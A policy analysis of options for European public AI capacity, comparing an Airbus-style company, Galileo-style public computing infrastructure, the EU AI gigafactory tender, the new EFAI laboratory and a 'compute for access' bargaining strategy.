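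They argue that government has to step in because private companies are unlikely to coordinate unless one of them expects to be bought. There is some evidence against this. In 2026 Airbus, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, Siemens and five other companies presented joint industrial AI projects in Paris, including a shared chip developer, according to the German aviation site airliners.de in *Europäische Industrie plant gemeinsamen KI-Chipentwickler für Luftfahrt*. But those companies mostly buy AI or supply the AI industry, and companies that sell rival models have much less reason to cooperate.

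### Running it as a utility

An appendix to the brief suggests that a national entity could operate as a public utility, like a water or electricity company. Tan and colleagues leave this choice to each country but think the utility model suits their plan.

A regulator usually limits what a utility can earn to a set return on its "regulated asset base", the pipes, wires and plants it needs for the service. If the base is worth €1 billion and the regulator allows a 6% return, the utility can earn €60 million a year on top of its costs. This gives the utility a good reason to invest in infrastructure while preventing it from raising prices freely. The utility can belong to the state or to private investors, or a company can run state-owned assets under a long contract.

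For AI, the asset base would be computing clusters, research infrastructure and data stores. In return, the entity would have to offer everyone affordable access to its models. A national commission would compare its prices with those of similar utilities and require independent safety audits, funded by a small charge on revenue. Part of the earnings would go to public datasets, creators of cultural works or civic uses. Other companies could bid to provide particular services if they could do so more cheaply or safely.

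Tan and colleagues see several risks. The utility might capture its regulator, a guaranteed profit might make it slow to innovate, and nobody can forecast well how much to invest. Because AI assets lose their value quickly, they suggest letting the utility recover its costs over two or three years. That would raise prices a great deal. Before any return to investors, customers would pay €20 million a year for a €1 billion dam if its cost were recovered over 50 years, but €333 million a year for a €1 billion computing cluster if its cost were recovered over three.

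A bigger difficulty is that an AI utility's customers could leave as easily as those of the British AI Corporation. Other utilities recover their costs because most of their customers have nowhere else to go. The regulator could permit an AI utility a 6% return but couldn't make anyone pay for it, so taxpayers would probably cover the shortfall. The utility model may therefore work better for the computing centres alone, which could rent out their chips to many developers, than for a company that depends on one family of models.

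### A small start and a planned end

The brief's first step is deliberately cheap. Tan and colleagues say that 10 people could build a basic product in three months, using existing open models and about 100,000 GPU-hours, which they estimate would cost roughly $150,000. That much computing would take about 46 chips running nonstop for the three months. The pilot would need only two laboratories and no approval from senior politicians. The consortium would begin with four laboratories rather than twenty.

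The $150,000 covers computing but not salaries. Spending it is still a reasonable way to test whether the laboratories can work together and whether anyone wants the product. It would show very little about whether they could pre-train a leading model, which would cost $2 billion by the brief's own figure, more than 13,000 times as much. Tan and colleagues accept that the project should not start with such a model. They would first build demand for existing open models and launch alongside a public project such as Swiss AI.

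Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025), a note published the following month, says the team was "actively incubating the idea" and that the proposal was already informing discussions with policymakers and national laboratories. The note names no government or laboratory that had agreed to join.

To limit political interference, the company would have no permanent national quotas for contributions, and members' roles would change with their abilities. Tan and colleagues cite Northvolt, a Swedish battery maker that went bankrupt, and the European cloud project Gaia-X as warnings about politically driven ventures, and the fusion project ITER and the Galileo satellites as examples of unreliable support. But Airbus also kept governments interested by giving each country a share of the work. A parliament that has funded the company for several years may not accept that another country now does the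 pre-training while its own country's laboratory checks translations.

The company would also have clear milestones and a plan for an orderly shutdown if it failed to grow or deliver. This responds to Seabright, who commented on the brief and thinks closing failing projects is what governments do worst. It also differs from what happened at Airbus, which a strict sales test would probably have closed in 1976 and a profit test could have closed at any time before 1990. Seabright also suggests that the difficulty of closing public projects may have been a strength in that case.

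A Public AI Company could be held to milestones even if it went years without a profit. The milestones would measure whether its models were close to the leading ones and whether people were choosing to use them. If neither was true after two or three model generations, there would be little reason to keep waiting for a commercial success like Airbus's A320.

### Aircraft and models

Tan and colleagues' comparison of aerospace in the 1960s with AI today is franker than the main text of their brief. They find that in both industries a few American firms led the market, governments regarded the industry as strategic, and entry was extremely expensive. Boeing's 747 cost $1–2 billion to develop, or roughly $10–20 billion in today's money.

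Tan and colleagues also list important differences between the aircraft and AI industries. Nobody could legally copy a Boeing design, whereas a new AI developer can start from an open model. Aircraft makers sell durable machines in large contracts, while AI companies mostly charge by use or subscription and update their products constantly. Aircraft customers in the 1960s were a small number of airlines and armed forces, many of them close to governments, but AI has hundreds of millions of users. They conclude that a new AI company would have to be more like a research laboratory than a traditional manufacturer.

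The analogy with Airbus is probably weakest on product life. Airbus built the A300 for 36 years, so a few bad years at the start mattered little, and profits from a good design could repay launch aid over decades. The brief describes AI releases as quarterly. A loan repaid from sales of one model would have to be paid back within a year or two, before a better model replaced it. Governments could instead lend against a series of models, since the team, data and software carry over from one to the next. The loan would then be more like permanent funding, and governments would find it harder to tell when the project had failed.

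Customers can also switch AI models much more easily than aircraft. An airline that buys an Airbus trains its pilots on it, stocks spare parts and may keep it for 25 years. A company that uses an AI model through an API can often move to another after changing some code and repeating its tests. A newcomer can therefore win a trial customer in an afternoon, whereas Airbus had to lend Eastern four aircraft for six months, but that customer can leave just as quickly when a competitor releases something better. Long-term business contracts and models adapted to a customer's own data would slow switching somewhat.

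Airbus also had few rivals. The brief lists two, Boeing and McDonnell Douglas. It omits Lockheed, whose TriStar competed with the A300, but Lockheed stopped building airliners in the 1980s. In AI, the brief's "near duopoly" already consists of three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Tan and colleagues also mention Meta and DeepSeek. They see an opening because most other companies are giving up pre-training, which they attribute to the leaders pulling ahead and to open models and distillation reducing profits. A public company would face the same problems, and would have an advantage only if its owners were willing to accept losses that private investors would not.

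Airbus is a good comparison when it comes to dependence on foreign suppliers. The first A300s flew with American engines, and Airbus became a serious competitor to Boeing without making everything in Europe. A Public AI Company that trained its models on Nvidia's chips would also depend on an American supplier, but its members would still decide what the product did and who could buy it.

Governments could also act as customers, as they did in the old aircraft market. Ministries, schools and hospitals in ten countries would give the company steady income and useful feedback, and they change suppliers less often than consumers do. Tan and colleagues warn that exclusive public contracts could crowd out private competitors and make a company dependent on the state, as they say happened with Europe's early chip subsidies. It would be safer to let the company bid for public contracts on the same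 terms as others, with extra credit for openness and local control, and to let ministries leave if its model fell too far behind.

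## Publicly owned infrastructure modelled on Galileo

Galileo is the EU's satellite navigation system. Its satellites broadcast timing signals that phones, ships and aircraft use to work out where they are. The service is free, though Europeans could already get a similar one free from the United States through the Global Positioning System (GPS). The EU owns the system, and companies build the satellites under contract. A public AI body modelled on Galileo would own infrastructure, guarantee access to it, and leave most of the products to others.

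### Why Europe wanted its own signal

GPS belongs to the US Department of Defense, which deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until May 2000. In 1994 the European Commission proposed that Europe enter satellite navigation. The European Court of Auditors' *The management of the Galileo programme's development and validation phase* (2009) lists three motives for Galileo: it would show that Europe could navigate independently, make money, and be the most advanced system available.

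Europe began with something smaller. EGNOS, a set of transponders and ground stations, corrects the signals of GPS and its Russian equivalent over Europe and warns users when they are unreliable. Galileo itself was the second stage, with 30 satellites and five planned services:

- an open signal, free for everyone;
- a "safety of life" service with guarantees for aviation and shipping;
- a commercial service with extra encrypted signals for paying users;
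- the Public Regulated Service, a restricted signal for emergency services, security forces and the military;
- a search-and-rescue service that picks up distress beacons.

### The concession that failed

In November 2000 the Commission expected Galileo to cost €3.3 billion, with taxpayers paying €1.8 billion, and to start commercial operation in 2008. A private company would win a concession to finance most of the satellites, run the system and recover its money through payments from users or public authorities. In March 2002 governments decided that private investors should cover at least two-thirds of deployment costs. The Commission said the system would need no public subsidies from 2007 onwards.

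Investors had good reasons to hesitate. Nobody knew how much customers would pay for a signal when GPS was free. The European Space Agency (ESA), an intergovernmental body separate from the EU, had designed the satellites, so the company would be responsible for faults in ESA's design. And no existing law or insurance policy covered the damage a signal failure might cause, such as a collision between ships.

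The European Court of Auditors found that the Commission had never compared the concession with buying the satellites, and that governments chose the concession because they could all agree on it. In 2005 the two rival groups of companies merged and made a joint bid, which ended the competition. Governments then blocked the talks for months while they argued over which companies would take part and where the headquarters and control centres would go. A mediator settled the dispute in December 2005, partly by adding ground facilities. The delay and the settlement cost an extra €103 million.

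The negotiations stalled in early 2007, with the programme five years late. That autumn the EU's governments agreed to finish Galileo by 2013 and to pay for all of it from the EU budget. The estimated cost of building it had by then risen to €5.6 billion, so the amount the public would pay had roughly tripled. The cost of the development phase alone had risen from €1.1 billion to €2.1 billion, partly because the first budget had no reserve. New security requirements in 2004 also led to about 1,000 requests for changes.

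Galileo's first services began in December 2016. According to Spatial Source's *Galileo over budget, 13 years behind schedule*, French auditors later expected the full system in about 2021, thirteen years late. ITS International's *Europe's satellite projects late and over budget* puts the total cost at US$11 billion. This figure probably includes some operating costs, which the original estimate left out, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

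### Who runs it now

The Commission has overall responsibility for Galileo and the EU owns its assets. ESA handles design and buys the satellites, and the EU Agency for the Space Programme (EUSPA) in Prague runs the services. The Bremen company OHB built most of the satellites. By the end of August 2026 Galileo had launched 34 operational satellites, of which 28 were in service.

Tan and colleagues cite Galileo in their Airbus proposal as an example of unreliable political support. The audit only partly supports this. National disputes over military use, private funding and contracts for each country's industry delayed the development phase by more than two years. But when the private money disappeared, governments paid for the whole system instead of cancelling it, and they are still paying for it more than 30 years after the first proposal.

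Management was at least as big a problem. The Galileo Joint Undertaking, which ran the programme from 2003 to 2006, was supposed to supervise ESA's technical work. But ESA was one of its founding members, with as many votes as the Commission on a board that decided everything by consensus. ESA's "fair return" rule, a form of work share, contributed to the problem. In its own reports, the agency blamed some of the delays on choosing subcontractors by nationality rather than by cost and schedule.

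The Centre for Future Generations favours a Joint Undertaking for its CERN for AI, partly because EuroHPC, which is also a Joint Undertaking, started so quickly. Galileo's Joint Undertaking is a less encouraging precedent. It took over a programme that was already late, and the auditors thought most of its failures were outside its control, but its legal form did not settle who was in charge. A new AI body would need to keep its contractors off its board, whatever form it took.

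### A Galileo for AI

Nobody appears to have published a full design for an AI institution modelled on Galileo. The closest proposals treat computing as public infrastructure but don't use the Galileo name. Tarkowski and Sieker's *European Public AI Policy Brief* calls for the EU to use its Frontier AI Initiative to build European computing capacity for open-source AI. Social Europe's *Why Europe Needs Its Own AI Infrastructure*, which argues for an AI version of Airbus, also starts from the computing centres that governments already fund.

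In a design based on Galileo, the EU or a group of middle powers would own several large computing centres. Companies would build and maintain them under contract, and a permanent agency like EUSPA would run them and promise set levels of service. Researchers and small companies would get a free allowance of computing time. Hospitals, ministries and armed forces would have secure capacity of their own, with priority in a crisis, as they do with Galileo's restricted signal. Larger companies could buy any remaining capacity.

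The agency could also run a good open-weight model on these machines and replace it whenever a better one appeared. That would resemble EGNOS, which improved the American GPS service years before Europe had its own system. It would be fairly cheap, though Europe would still depend on others for each new model.

The free allowance would be the hardest part to copy. Any number of people can use Galileo's open signal at once, but the agency would have to ration computing time. Someone would have to decide, for example, whether a university in Lisbon or a start-up in Warsaw needed it more.

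### The AI factories

The EU's "AI factories" already follow part of this design. An AI factory combines a public supercomputer with a team that helps people use it. EuroHPC owns the supercomputers, either alone or jointly with the countries that host them. National computing centres operate them, and the EU and the participating countries share the cost.

EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) counts 19 AI factories, some still being set up, and 13 "antennas", smaller support centres linked to them. They offer free help to start-ups and other small companies. Researchers, companies and public bodies can apply for time on EuroHPC's 12 supercomputers. The most powerful, JUPITER in Germany, has the equivalent of about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

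The AI factories are the part of European AI policy most like Galileo, but they are small. To train GPT-5, OpenAI reportedly used about four times as many chips as the JUPITER supercomputer has, and JUPITER also has to serve scientists whose work doesn't involve AI.

### The gigafactory call

The planned AI gigafactories are much larger and have a different owner. Von der Leyen announced them in Paris in February 2025, and the Commission first spoke of a €20 billion fund for four or five sites. Open Future's *Who Controls Europe's AI Future?* places the fund within a wider promise to mobilise €200 billion for AI, of which companies pledged €150 billion.

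EuroHPC opened the call for tenders for up to seven sites on 30 July 2026. The headline sum is about €30 billion, which Bertuzzi's *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* breaks down into roughly €5 billion from the EU, €5 billion from national governments and €20 billion from private investors. Only €1 billion of the EU's share is firm. The rest depends on the EU budget for 2028–2034, which governments are still negotiating.

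The detailed terms are in EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Each site would open at a smaller size and expand if the later funding arrived.

| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size at first, in H100 equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
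| Firm EU money per site | €100 million | €200 million |
| Possible further EU money per site | €400 million | €800 million |

Participating countries must at least match the EU's funding, which cannot exceed 17% of a site's spending on computing equipment. If all seven sites expanded, they would together have the equivalent of at least 600,000 H100s, controlled by seven different groups. That total is probably about two-thirds of the computing power in the Centre for Future Generations' 2024 plan, whose 400,000 chips were a newer and faster type.

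The private groups that win the tender will own the gigafactories and must pay for the land, buildings, chips and running costs. In return, the EU and national governments promise to buy computing time at agreed prices for five years, as what the tender calls an "anchor customer". A winning group can show this promise to its banks as proof of steady income.

This is much closer to the Galileo concession of 2002 than to Galileo today. As in 2002, taxpayers cover about a third of the investment, and private investors are supposed to finance most of it and earn their money back from users.

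The gigafactory plan avoids some of Galileo's mistakes. The auditors thought the partnership most comparable to Galileo's was Skynet, a British military communications system with a secure source of income from the Ministry of Defence. The gigafactories will also have a secure customer from the start. Each group designs its own site around chips that other data centres already use, so it doesn't inherit a public agency's design. The public pays nothing until a site passes a technical audit, so the builder bears the cost of construction delays.

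Market risk is also lower. Computing power is scarce and companies already pay for it, whereas nobody had a record of selling navigation signals. But the gigafactories will compete with American cloud companies that buy far more chips and often pay less for electricity. If private customers don't come, governments may face the same choice as in 2007, between paying more and abandoning a project they have called strategic, though this time they wouldn't own the machines.

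National budgets are already causing delays. EuroHPC JU first set a deadline of 12 November 2026 for all tenders. The deadline for large sites then moved to 3 December. EuroHPC JU has since extended the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 so that governments can finish their budget procedures and commit money. The first sites were due to open by mid-2028, which now looks optimistic for the medium ones.

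Countries are also competing over location again. Ten want to host a gigafactory, and Bertuzzi reports that France intends to do so alone. Haeck (2026) reports in *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* that Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain are backing plans for the largest sites. The Commission raised the number of sites to seven partly to spread them around Europe. Spreading sites is easier with data centres than with a satellite system because each data centre can work by itself, but seven sites will be less useful than one or two for training a very large model.

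### Who gets the time

The EU and the contributing governments will give their share of the time to public projects, research centres and AI laboratories of their choice. Part of it will go to developers who train or adapt their own models. The rest, between 40% and 50% in the first contracts, will go to ready-made services, such as access to a model that is already running, mainly for public administrations and small companies.

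The public share may be smaller than the headline figures suggest. The firm public money, €1 billion from the EU and at least as much from governments, comes to €400 million a year over five years. If an hour on the equivalent of one H100 costs €2, including support, that would buy about 200 million chip-hours a year, or the full-time use of roughly 23,000 chips across all seven sites. This is about a tenth of the gigafactories' minimum capacity at opening and slightly less than JUPITER has now. Full funding of the second phase would raise total public spending to five times the firm amount.

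To train a large model, a developer would also need many of those chips in one place at the same time. Under the tender, each gigafactory would provide this only "on a best-efforts basis" and by mutual agreement. This is much weaker than the continuity Galileo promises to users of its restricted signal. If the EU wants to train a leading model on these machines, it should negotiate a firm right to a large block of chips before it signs the contracts.

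### How European the gigafactories would be

The tender requires a company or public body under EU control to lead each group, and staff in the EU to run the critical systems. Operational data must stay in the EU. A public board must approve any major change of ownership and any access for foreign users who might raise security concerns.

The sovereignty rules have a large exception. A gigafactory may rent capacity to a global cloud company, and the services that company sells to its own customers need not meet the rules, although checks on the final users would still apply. An American company could therefore use part of a gigafactory to sell its own cloud services on American chips. The tender allows this because such customers could help fill a new site quickly.

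European companies had raised the issue before the call opened. In March 2026, a group representing more than 3,000 of them wrote to EuroHPC's governing board in support of the gigafactories. The title of the letter, European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), suggests that they wanted the selection process to protect European control.

Chips are a harder problem than cloud contracts. The Commission has signed memoranda with three American companies, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. The tender requires plans for European software within four years of opening but only encourages European chips. Critics quoted by The Next Web (2026) say that renting capacity on foreign hardware creates an illusion of independence, and that Europe lacks chips and models more than it lacks buildings.

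"Illusion" seems too strong. A foreign government that stopped selling chips to Europe couldn't easily switch off the ones already running there, so a gigafactory would give Europe a few years of protection. Europe could build Galileo's satellites itself, but it can't yet build competitive AI chips. When the gigafactory's first chips wore out or fell too far behind, Europe would have to buy replacements from the same suppliers.

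### Satellites and computing centres

Galileo was worth having even though it arrived late, because navigation signals change slowly. A receiver that could use Galileo in 2016 can still use it today, and its satellites have a design life of about 12 years. A computing centre that opened thirteen years late would miss about three generations of equipment if AI chips last four years on average, as Petropoulos and colleagues assume.

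This weakens the case for public ownership of the chips, though not of everything else. Buying computing time leaves the risk of obsolescence with the private owner, which is sensible so long as the price reflects that risk. Under the tender, bidders quote prices for the whole contract of up to six and a half years, and they may charge as much for a given amount of computing in the second phase as in the first. If computing keeps getting cheaper, governments could be paying well above the market rate by 2031.

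Land, buildings and grid connections last much longer than chips, and a shortage of power is one of the main limits on new data centres. A body modelled on Galileo could own the sites and their grid connections and let companies install and replace the machines. Governments would keep a useful site even if the operator went bankrupt. The gigafactory call does the reverse by linking the EU's contribution to spending on computing equipment and leaving the buildings to the private groups.

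Galileo also works alongside GPS, and most new phones use both, so people benefit from Galileo without having to choose it. When a fault took Galileo's services offline for about a week in July 2019, most of these phones carried on with GPS. AI models don't combine like this, so someone has to pick a European model over an American one, or at least build a product that can switch between them. A public computing centre depends less on that choice than a public chatbot does, because it can run any open-weight model its users prefer.

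Supplying satellite services didn't guarantee that people made full use of them. *Use of EU space services needs an extra boost* (European Court of Auditors, 2021) concluded that the EU had not done enough to get the full benefit of its space programmes, which had cost about €18 billion by then. Phone makers could at least add Galileo to their products at little cost. A small company that receives free chip-hours still needs engineers who can use them, so the AI factories' support teams may matter as much as their machines.

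The largest difference is that Galileo's signal is the finished service, while computing is only part of what an AI developer needs. An AI factory without a good research team will not produce a good model, however many chips it has. So a body modelled on Galileo could make Europe a safer place to run AI and give European researchers more computing without producing a new European model. Governments that want such a model also have to decide which team gets the machines. EFAI, the laboratory launched in Paris, is meant to be such a team and will use public computing.

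## A non-profit laboratory with public computing and private money

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris on 2 December 2026. They want to create a laboratory that researches new kinds of AI and publishes its results. Governments would give it time on public supercomputers, and companies would provide most of the cash.

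### One project with two names

The Élysée calls the project an initiative, while Telecompaper calls it the "European Future AI Lab". The initiative is the founders' agreement to pool their resources to build the laboratory, which doesn't exist yet.

EFAI is probably the Frontier AI Initiative under a new name, though the founders don't seem to have said so publicly. EFAI has the same aims as the planned non-profit laboratory that *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described in February: to attract top researchers, do research too early-stage for companies to sell, and produce start-ups.

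Two other projects are separate from EFAI, and their figures are not part of its budget. Germany's innovation agency SPRIND is running a competition called Next Frontier AI to create three new European laboratories. It has €125 million, according to TechCentral.ie's *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort* (2026). Airbus and seven other companies presented a joint programme of industrial projects at the same Paris summit. Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris tech creators summit* (2026) reports that those projects could generate up to €150 billion a year.

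### Research beyond language models

The Élysée describes the laboratory's work under the heading "Beyond Large Language Models". A large language model learns mainly by predicting the next piece of a text. EFAI is meant to look for other approaches through projects that are too long-term for venture capital alone and need more computing and engineering than a university can provide.

Bertuzzi lists four early priorities from the February plans:

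- reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards;
- agentic AI, which carries out tasks with many steps;
- physical AI, which controls robots and other machines;
- world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change.

A robot's world model might predict that a cup pushed off a table will fall and break. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) also gives models of the physical world as an example of what EFAI will study. That is weak confirmation, because AI agents wrote the article from another outlet's report and nobody checked it before publication.

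This list is less unusual than the heading suggests. The leading companies already use reinforcement learning heavily to train their language models, and most sell agents. World models are further from current products, but private investors have backed them too. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded a company in Paris to build them. So the gap between venture capital and universities is probably narrower than the Élysée implies, though a non-profit could still publish work that a company would keep to itself.

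Looking for new methods is nevertheless a sensible choice for a laboratory that couldn't outspend the leading companies. But like the Centre for Future Generations' plan, it does little to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers in the next few years.

If EFAI did publish a better design, foreign companies could profit most from it, as they did from CERN's World Wide Web. OpenAI similarly built ChatGPT on the transformer, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. The founders want to keep leading researchers in Europe and help them start companies, which seems to be their answer to this problem. The people who make a discovery usually understand it best, so this could give Europe a lead of some months, but the start-ups would still need money and chips to use that lead.

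### The money

The private partners have promised €800 million over five years. The Élysée names two of them, Schwarz Digits and AMD. Schwarz Digits is the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl, and it sells cloud computing. AMD is Nvidia's main rival in AI chips. How much each is paying doesn't seem to be public.

€800 million over five years is €160 million a year. If public supercomputers cover most of the computing, the laboratory can spend most of this on people. The full amount would pay for 320 staff at €500,000 each, the average that the Centre for Future Generations assumed for its CERN for AI, or 640 at half that. Either would make it a large research laboratory, and it could offer salaries that universities can't match.

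The participating countries plan to add 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. That equals about 11,400 chips running nonstop, or a little under half of the JUPITER supercomputer if the chips are as fast as Nvidia's H100. Older chips do much less computing per hour, so the contribution is hard to judge until governments say which machines they will use.

The total is unclear. The Élysée says the first stage will provide "more than 1bn EUR", which leaves at least €200 million after the private money. This could be public cash or the value of the computing. At €2 an hour, 500 million GPU-hours would be worth €1 billion, bringing the total to about €1.8 billion. For the total to be only €1 billion, the founders would have to value an hour at 40 cents, far below the usual price. So at least some of the computing probably comes on top of the €1 billion.

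The private money is also firmer than the public computing. The Élysée calls the money a commitment, but says only that countries are "planning" to provide the computing. Scientists already face long queues for many public supercomputers. A country that promises EFAI several million computing hours will have to take them from other users or buy new machines.

The supercomputer Alice Recoque could help EFAI. It will be Europe's second exascale machine and will arrive in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). It will be in France and use AMD's chips. In April 2026, AMD (2026) signed a letter of intent with the French government that covers Alice Recoque and training for French researchers and start-ups. If EFAI used the machine, AMD would be both its funder and its chip supplier. AMD would have an interest in this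 because most AI researchers write their software for Nvidia's chips. EFAI might also benefit from having AMD's engineers available, but its researchers should be free to choose another machine.

### The legal form

EFAI is to become a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC). The EU created this legal form in 2022 so that groups of at least three member countries could run digital projects together, and the first consortia date from 2024. The Commission has promised to speed up its approval of EFAI.

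An EDIC can admit companies and non-EU countries as members if its statutes allow, but the EU countries must together hold a majority of the votes, however much money the others contribute. AMD and Schwarz Digits therefore couldn't outvote the seven governments, even if private partners paid for nearly everything except the computing. Being able to end their funding when it came up for renewal would probably give them more influence than voting would.

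An EDIC lets seven willing countries go ahead without the other 20, unlike the Joint Undertaking that Petropoulos and colleagues preferred for their CERN for AI. This makes an EDIC a practical choice for a project that is already behind schedule.

According to Telecompaper, work should start in the second quarter of 2027, four to seven months after the launch. That looks optimistic, since even EuroHPC needed ten months. EFAI could perhaps hire its first researchers through an existing institute while it waits for approval.

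### What the founders have settled

In February, according to Bertuzzi, the planners hadn't decided on the laboratory's funding, location or leadership. By December they had found most of the funding but had apparently not announced a site or a director.

So far, only the role of Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, is clear. Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) reports that he is on EFAI's advisory committee. Such a committee can suggest research topics or candidates for director, but it doesn't run the laboratory.

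| Question | Known so far | Apparently still open |
|---|---|---|
| What does it make? | Research on new kinds of AI, and start-ups | Whether it will also release models for general use |
| Who owns it? | Seven countries, through an EDIC that still needs approval | Whether private partners become members |
| Who pays? | Companies: €800 million over five years. Countries: computing time | Each partner's share, the source of the remaining money, and funding after five years |
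| Who decides? | EU countries must hold most of the votes | The director, each country's votes, and who chooses the projects |
| Where does the work happen? | In a dedicated laboratory | The city, and which supercomputers it will use |
| Who may use the results? | The founders promise open science | Ownership of patents and software, and any special rights for funders or start-ups |

Ownership of results is probably the most urgent open question. Suppose a team at the laboratory invents a better way to train robots and leaves to start a company. Under strict open science rules, the team would publish its method and code first, and its company would compete with everyone else who had read them. If the team could keep the code, investors would be more interested, but taxpayers would have provided the computing for a private product. Either policy is defensible, but the laboratory's founders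 should choose one before the first team wants to leave, because by then the people affected will have their own money at stake.

The funders' rights matter for the same reason. A company that pays tens of millions of euros might reasonably expect to have its name on the building and to meet the researchers. Early access to results would be a much larger favour and hard to reconcile with open science. The founders could show what the funders were promised by publishing the funding agreements.

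### Similarities to CERN, Airbus and Galileo

EFAI takes from CERN the idea that several countries should pay for a laboratory that none of them would build alone, and that the laboratory should publish its work. It lacks most of the other features that CAIRNE considers essential to CERN, such as a treaty and purely public funding. CERN owns its main machine, whereas EFAI would borrow time on machines that others own and need. All of EFAI's founding countries belong to the EU, so it gives up the wider membership that a treaty allows.

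EFAI resembles Airbus mostly in its politics. A small group of governments led by France and Germany has gone ahead without waiting for the rest of Europe, and others may join later, as Spain did with Airbus. But governments lent money to Airbus, whereas in EFAI companies provide the cash, and the laboratory they fund has nothing to sell. Any profits will go to the start-ups and their investors. Governments could copy launch aid by asking each start-up for a small share of its later revenue in return for the computing it used, but they don't seem to have proposed this.

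Like Galileo, EFAI uses publicly owned equipment to make Europe less dependent on the United States. Its funding looks more like that of Galileo's failed concession, which also relied on private money. Unlike Galileo's investors, EFAI's partners aren't counting on user fees, so weak demand won't drive them away, but a change of strategy at AMD or Schwarz Digits might. Governments rescued Galileo when its private money disappeared, but they might find it easier to let a research laboratory close.

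EFAI has almost nothing in common with the BBC. It won't make a product for the public, so it can't do much about public distrust of AI.

### First reactions

Coverage in the first three days mostly repeated the founders' announcement, and researchers don't seem to have criticised EFAI in detail yet. But several groups had already taken positions relevant to it.

The Centre for Future Generations supported the Frontier AI Initiative and listed five things the project had to get right: its mission, the sharing of resources, security, leadership and governance. The Centre wanted the mission to focus on AI that people can understand and control, whereas the Élysée's statement of EFAI's aims gives more attention to talent, breakthroughs and start-ups. The Centre also thought the laboratory should do security-sensitive research in-house, which would be difficult to combine with open science. EFAI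 could have both open and closed departments, but it would have to say so early, because its promise of openness will attract some researchers.

In October 2026, 59 European entrepreneurs, scientists and other leaders published an open letter, The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026). One of their five priorities was "flagship institutions" for European talent, which is close to what EFAI promises. They also warned that anything left out of the EU's 2028–2034 budget would not exist before 2035. EFAI's private money runs out around the end of 2031. If the founders want EU money to replace it, they have to ask for it in the current budget negotiations, before the laboratory has produced any results.

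*Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität* (Glauner, Ommer and colleagues, 2026) collects comments from five German researchers, including CAIRNE's chair Holger Hoos, on a German government deal with Nvidia. Their overall view was that such deals are sensible but can't replace European hardware and software. The same seems true of AMD's part in EFAI. They also thought Europe had its best chance of catching up in specific applications of AI, which is less risky than EFAI's search for new basic methods.

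Tarkowski and Sieker, in *Public AI Policy Brief*, warn that without its own approach, Europe could spend billions on the AI race and end up more dependent. EFAI at least has a different approach from the leading companies. The supercomputers it uses and the buyers of its start-ups will partly determine whether it makes Europe less dependent. An American company could acquire a successful start-up, as AMD acquired Silo.

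## The case against building a new public developer

EFAI is due to spend at least €1 billion on a new laboratory. Many people who share its founders' worries would spend public money on something else, and most of them cite the same episode. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced that governments and institutions in 15 partner countries would get Mythos, its most advanced model. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version (Winter-Levy et al., *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order.

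Leicht thinks the American government was worried about cybersecurity at home and chose export controls because they worked fastest. If so, its allies lost access to the models as a side effect. Critics of a public developer mostly agree that this kind of dependence is dangerous, but they doubt that building another model is the best protection.

### Bargaining for access

One alternative is to make American companies and their government need Europe too. *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario that appeared on 11 June 2026, the day before the cut-off, made this position well known. In Caudron's summary in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, a European civil servant fails to persuade her superiors to invest in AI, and by 2031 the EU is close to falling apart. The scenario proposes much more computing power in Europe. According to its critic Cristina Caffarra, part of the plan is to offer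 American cloud companies energy and permitting incentives in exchange for guaranteed access to frontier models.

The most detailed plan of this kind is *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026). The German economist Monika Schnitzer convened the group behind it, and Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank, edited it. Its advisers include the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager. The group says it took no money or direction from companies, governments or EU institutions, and that the text is not a consensus document. The strategy considers building a European frontier model but concentrates on securing foreign ones, because building one would cost so much. The group estimates that a serious attempt would cost about €800 billion over the first three years, according to Nič's *Evropa a špičková AI* (2026). The group thinks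 a half-hearted attempt would probably be the worst choice.

EFAI's budget is roughly a thousandth of that. But EFAI is looking for new methods, so this conclusion applies to it only if governments treat it as a substitute for access to the leading models.

The group recommends "compute for access", in which a host country would offer an AI company a data centre site and a fast permit. AI companies are short of places where they can build quickly. Europe has cheap electricity in France, Scandinavia and the Iberian peninsula, and old industrial sites with large grid connections in Germany and Poland. In return for the site and permit, the company would sign a contract giving Europeans the same access as customers in its home country, including to restricted programmes such as the one that first gave Mythos to selected American partners. A company that broke the contract would lose its favourable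 electricity supply and, in the extreme case, the use of its chips.

This option would also be expensive. The group wants Europe's share of the world's AI computing to rise from about 5% to 15% by 2030 (Stanciuc, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say...*, 2026). Schnitzer puts the investment at around €1.3 trillion (medianet, *Experten legen Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb vor*, 2026), which is more than the estimated cost of building a frontier model. But foreign companies would pay for much of it, because they expect to earn the money back.

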